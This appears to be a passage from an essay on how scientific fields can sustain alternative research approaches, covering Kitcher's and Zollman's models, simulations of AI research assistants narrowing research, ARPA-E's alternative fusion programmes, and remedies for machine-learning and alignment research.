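A field can keep its shared tools and avoid lock-in if some people are already working on a second approach when the first one falls short. In fusion, German researchers kept working on stellarators while most of the money went to tokamaks. But anyone who works on an approach that colleagues consider weaker takes a personal risk for the benefit of the whole field. Philosophers of science have used simple models to study how many people should take that risk and what would persuade them to.

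### How many people should work on the weaker approach?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all use the one they agree is more likely to work. It fails, and nobody finds the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had tried the other method. Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists kept developing the theory, which turned out to be broadly right.

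An invented example shows how much a field can gain by dividing its effort. Ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and n people working on an approach have these chances of success:

chance that A succeeds = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^n)

chance that B succeeds = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^n)

A's chance of success can never exceed 80%, and B's can never exceed 40%. Each extra person working on an approach halves the gap to its limit, so the first few people matter far more than the last few. The table assumes that the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

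| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% | 8.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 79.8% | 20.0% | 83.9% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 79.7% | 30.0% | 85.8% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 79.4% | 35.0% | 86.6% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 78.8% | 37.5% | 86.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

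Moving three people to B lowers A's chance of success by half a percentage point but raises the field's overall chance from 80% to about 87%. The gain depends on the two approaches failing for different reasons. If B could work only when A did, moving people to it would not help.

The last two columns show why people might spread out without anyone telling them to. Kitcher supposed that scientists want a prize and that everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. The first person to move to B has no competition there, so their chance of a prize rises from 8% to 20%. Others follow until seven people are on A and three on B. A fourth person who moved to B would see their chance fall from 11.3% to 9.4%, and anyone who went back to A would also lower their chance. Wanting the prize is therefore enough to bring the group close to the best possible split.

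This result depends on several assumptions. Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, while the table allows both to succeed and gives each successful approach its own prize. If successful approaches had to share one prize, the group would settle at eight and two. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have argued that slightly weaker assumptions change the behaviour of Kitcher's model a great deal. The result also requires scientists to know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed. Kitcher replied that they usually have some sense of when a method is overcrowded.

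### When nobody gains by going first

Ambition does not lead researchers to switch approaches when the new one needs tools that do not yet exist. Suppose approach B produces nothing until three people work on it, because its software takes three people to build. The first person to switch gives up an 8% chance of a prize and gets nothing in return, while three people who switch together each have an 11.7% chance. Kitcher saw this problem and suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve it by moving the whole group at once.

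Now suppose that those three people spend all their time building the tools, so only the people who join after them add to B's chance of success. A group of five would do best, but each member would have only a 6% chance of a prize, so no laboratory would volunteer. Yet with five people on each approach, the field's chance of success would be 84% instead of 80%.

A funder can solve this by hiring three more people to build B's tools. The ten researchers then face the original choice and split seven to three without being paid to move. That may be much cheaper than paying established scientists to change topic, which Myers estimated could take millions of dollars per scientist.

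In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) reviewed many ways to keep several approaches alive. One of the three they found most promising was for funders to coordinate research topics. One reason is that everybody benefits when a scientist explores an unlikely idea, but the scientist bears the burden, so scientists do less of this than the field needs. The other two were requiring companies to share their research and promoting the work of scholars whom their fields tend to ignore.

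### Would it help if researchers heard less from one another?

Shared tools also spread results quickly, and in some models this can lead a field to the wrong conclusion. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so two of them test the new one. Each test has a 40% chance of giving a misleading result.

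There is a 16% chance that both tests mislead. If they do, and all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and all of them go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from working on the old one, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and tested the new treatment again.

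Zollman ran computer simulations of small groups. Groups in which each member heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everybody heard from everybody, but took much longer. They were more accurate because a run of bad luck affected only part of the group, while other members kept testing. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that stubborn researchers have a similar effect. When he combined stubbornness with limited communication, the groups never agreed.

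The history of stomach ulcers fits this account. Wu and O'Connor describe how a flawed 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The field blamed stomach acid for ulcers until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s showed otherwise.

However, limited communication helps only in a narrow set of cases. Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other values. In groups of ten, the advantage of limited communication was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With the original success rates and 100 researchers, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time and needed about 20 rounds. Sparsely connected groups always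 chose correctly but needed 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many.

Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that leave everyone with all the evidence, such as having researchers keep testing an unpromising theory or requiring more data to settle a question. In all the models they discuss, a field needs a period in which people try different things. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment that points to a compromise. Groups whose members saw one another's solutions every third round seemed to get the benefits of both independence and copying.

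### When a tool gives everyone the same advice

A tool can also narrow a field by recommending the same choice to all its users. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this for AI research assistants. Each simulated community has 100 researchers, and each researcher's project consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. An AI tool can advise on ten of those choices. In the main version, the value of each choice depends on nine others, much as a statistical method may suit one experiment but not another. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful colleague, tries changing one choice without help, or asks the tool. The researcher keeps a change only if it improves the project.

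In the first test, the tool recommended that everyone copy the most successful researcher's choices, and projects became 25% less varied on average. The communities ended up with better projects only when the ten choices the tool covered had little to do with the other ten, and the gains were largest when researchers didn't consult it too often. Otherwise the advice made no difference or did harm. Communities of researchers with narrow skills kept a small gain. Those with broad skills often did better at first and then fell behind communities that had no tool, because everyone had settled too early on the same projects.

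Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. Copying a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth, instead of always copying the best one, helped only where the uniform advice had already worked. Suggesting the best single change to each researcher's own project helped in a much wider range of cases. But they gave this personalised tool perfect knowledge of how any change would turn out, and the simulated researchers could tell at once whether advice was good. Real tools don't have that knowledge and real researchers can't judge advice that quickly, so the result is best read as a warning about uniform defaults. The opening example in the TransformerLens instructions, which loads GPT-2 small, is a mild default of this kind.

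### What happened when the US paid for other kinds of fusion

American fusion programmes have tried the funder's remedy. The Department of Energy supported a range of less developed fusion designs until around 2010, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (Hsu, Handley and colleagues, 2025). In 2014 the department's agency for risky energy projects, ARPA-E, started a programme called ALPHA. JASON (2018), a group of scientists who advise the US government, put ALPHA's budget at $30 million over three years, or little more than $3 million for each of its nine teams.

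Nehl, Umstattd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* that the program chose designs based on the density of their fuel. ITER will hold about 10¹⁴ nuclei per cubic centimetre for a long time, which takes a huge machine. The National Ignition Facility in California squeezes its fuel to more than 10²⁶ for an instant, which takes very powerful lasers. ALPHA funded designs between 10¹⁸ and 10²³, where several analyses suggested that a working machine might cost much less. Few people had tried designs in that range, so there was little data to test those analyses against.

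Researchers at the University of Washington and Lawrence Livermore revived the pinch, which most of the field had given up decades earlier because the plasma kept breaking up. They made the plasma flow along its length at different speeds in the centre and at the edge, which stops small kinks from growing. The plasma stayed stable for 5 to 20 millionths of a second at an estimated 500 to 1,000 electronvolts. That is comparable to the temperatures in the Soviet T-3 tokamak in the 1960s, though T-3 held its plasma about a thousand times longer. The team founded Zap Energy, which had raised $160 million in a funding round by July 2022, according to ARPA-E's *Zap Energy and the pursuit of lower cost fusion energy* (2022).

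ARPA-E's next programme, BETHE, spent $48.4 million on 18 projects. A new approach looks bad beside a highly developed one, so each design entered at the highest milestone anyone had reached with it and had to aim for a higher one. A magnetic mirror therefore did not have to compete with a tokamak. The milestones ranged from a theoretical argument that the design could produce net energy to high values of the triple product. ARPA-E would not accept a design that needed more than $10 million to reach its next milestone, and applicants had to show how a power plant could eventually cost less than $2 billion.

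BETHE also paid for shared tools that did not favour one design. "Capability teams" offered computer models, engineering help and measuring instruments to several projects, and ARPA-E did not let them advocate any particular design. Eight separate projects, together costing about $8 million, developed instruments that researchers could move between laboratories, as the British team had taken its laser to T-3. ARPA-E and another office also spent about $30 million together on materials and fuel systems that a commercial fusion plant would need.

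By late 2024, nine of BETHE's 11 design and component projects were still active, and five university or national laboratory projects had become companies. One of them, Realta Fusion, grew out of a $10.3 million mirror project at the University of Wisconsin. Several of the companies that investors have backed therefore started with public money, so the investors' choices are a less independent check on the tokamak than they seem.

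This is good evidence that a few million dollars can restart an abandoned approach. It is much weaker evidence that any of these approaches will beat the tokamak, because a team can stay active and raise money without producing a good plasma. Former ARPA-E staff wrote the BETHE review, and Hsu now works for an investment firm. Private interest in fusion was already rising, and nobody compared the funded teams with similar teams that ARPA-E had turned down. Still, these programmes and ARPA-E's other fusion projects of the period cost about $140 million, well under 1% of the most often quoted price of ITER.

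### How these remedies apply to software and benchmarks

BETHE's rule could also help the untuned machine learning method in the earlier example, which scored 65 against a record of 80. A funder or reviewer could ask whether a fixed amount of money and computing can raise its score to 70, rather than whether it beats the record. However, a method could keep beating its own record without ever becoming useful. ARPA-E guarded against this with its cost target, and a research funder could agree in advance on a later test against the leading method. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes was such a test, though it came only after a large investment.

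Retiring a benchmark works only if the people whose approval researchers need stop accepting scores on it. Researchers kept using the withdrawn face datasets, and conferences and funders are better placed than a dataset's owner to prevent that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes adopting stricter standards in alignment research as the same kind of problem, because whoever adopts them first is at a disadvantage. Navaie proposes rules that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply, but has so far tested them on only eight papers.

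The easiest remedy to provide is a tool that works with many models, such as TransformerLens or nnsight. But nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have used these tools to move to newer models. A maintainer who wants to encourage such moves could, with almost no work, change the first model loaded in the tool's instructions.

### What it costs to spread out

A field that divides its effort can end up with groups too small to finish anything. In the invented example, a field of three people should put everyone on A, which gives a 70% chance of success, compared with 68% if one person moves to B. The danger is greater when each approach needs its own tools. Ten people spread evenly over five approaches that each need three people would produce nothing. Kitcher found that everyone should work on the most promising approach if progress is slow until enough people have joined and an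 approach needs the whole workforce to reach its full potential.

Spreading out also makes results harder to compare, as it has with safety benchmarks, and it duplicates work. Five small groups may write five versions of the same software, each with its own mistakes.

Small groups also have fewer people to check their results, and checking already seems rare in alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This is only a first indication, because he coded all ten papers himself and the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. If the finding is roughly right, funders who pay for a second approach should also pay somebody to check it.

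### Costly facilities and cheap software need different remedies

| Remedy | Costly facilities | Cheap software and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials that each approach has to pass on its own terms | Useful until the next step needs a large machine | Useful at every stage, and much cheaper |
| Tools that serve several approaches | Portable instruments, computer models and materials research | Adapters for many models, and varied defaults |
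| A fixed retirement date | Useful only with a second use or a place for the staff to go | Useful if conferences and funders act together |
| A funder who pays for the first tools | Essential, because no laboratory can pay alone | Useful for kernels and other software that few people need at first |

A costly facility comes close to Kitcher's case of an approach that needs the whole workforce. Few fields can afford two reactor-sized machines, so the time to try several designs is before anyone signs the contracts for the first. But if size matters as much to other designs as it does to the tokamak, small trials will make those designs look worse than they are. A $10 million trial can show whether a plasma is stable, but finding out how well the design performs may still require an expensive second machine. Facilities can also be designed with other uses in mind, since even SLAC's accelerator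 turned out to have some.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a field can support many approaches if people are willing to write and maintain the code. But researchers have limited time for that work and for tuning new methods.

Some AI research, including work on language models designed to be interpretable, now costs as much as a research facility. A shared computing service could host these models alongside ordinary ones, as NDIF does for large open models. Its managers would then need a rule like BETHE's, setting aside some computing time for projects that can't yet compete with the most popular ones.
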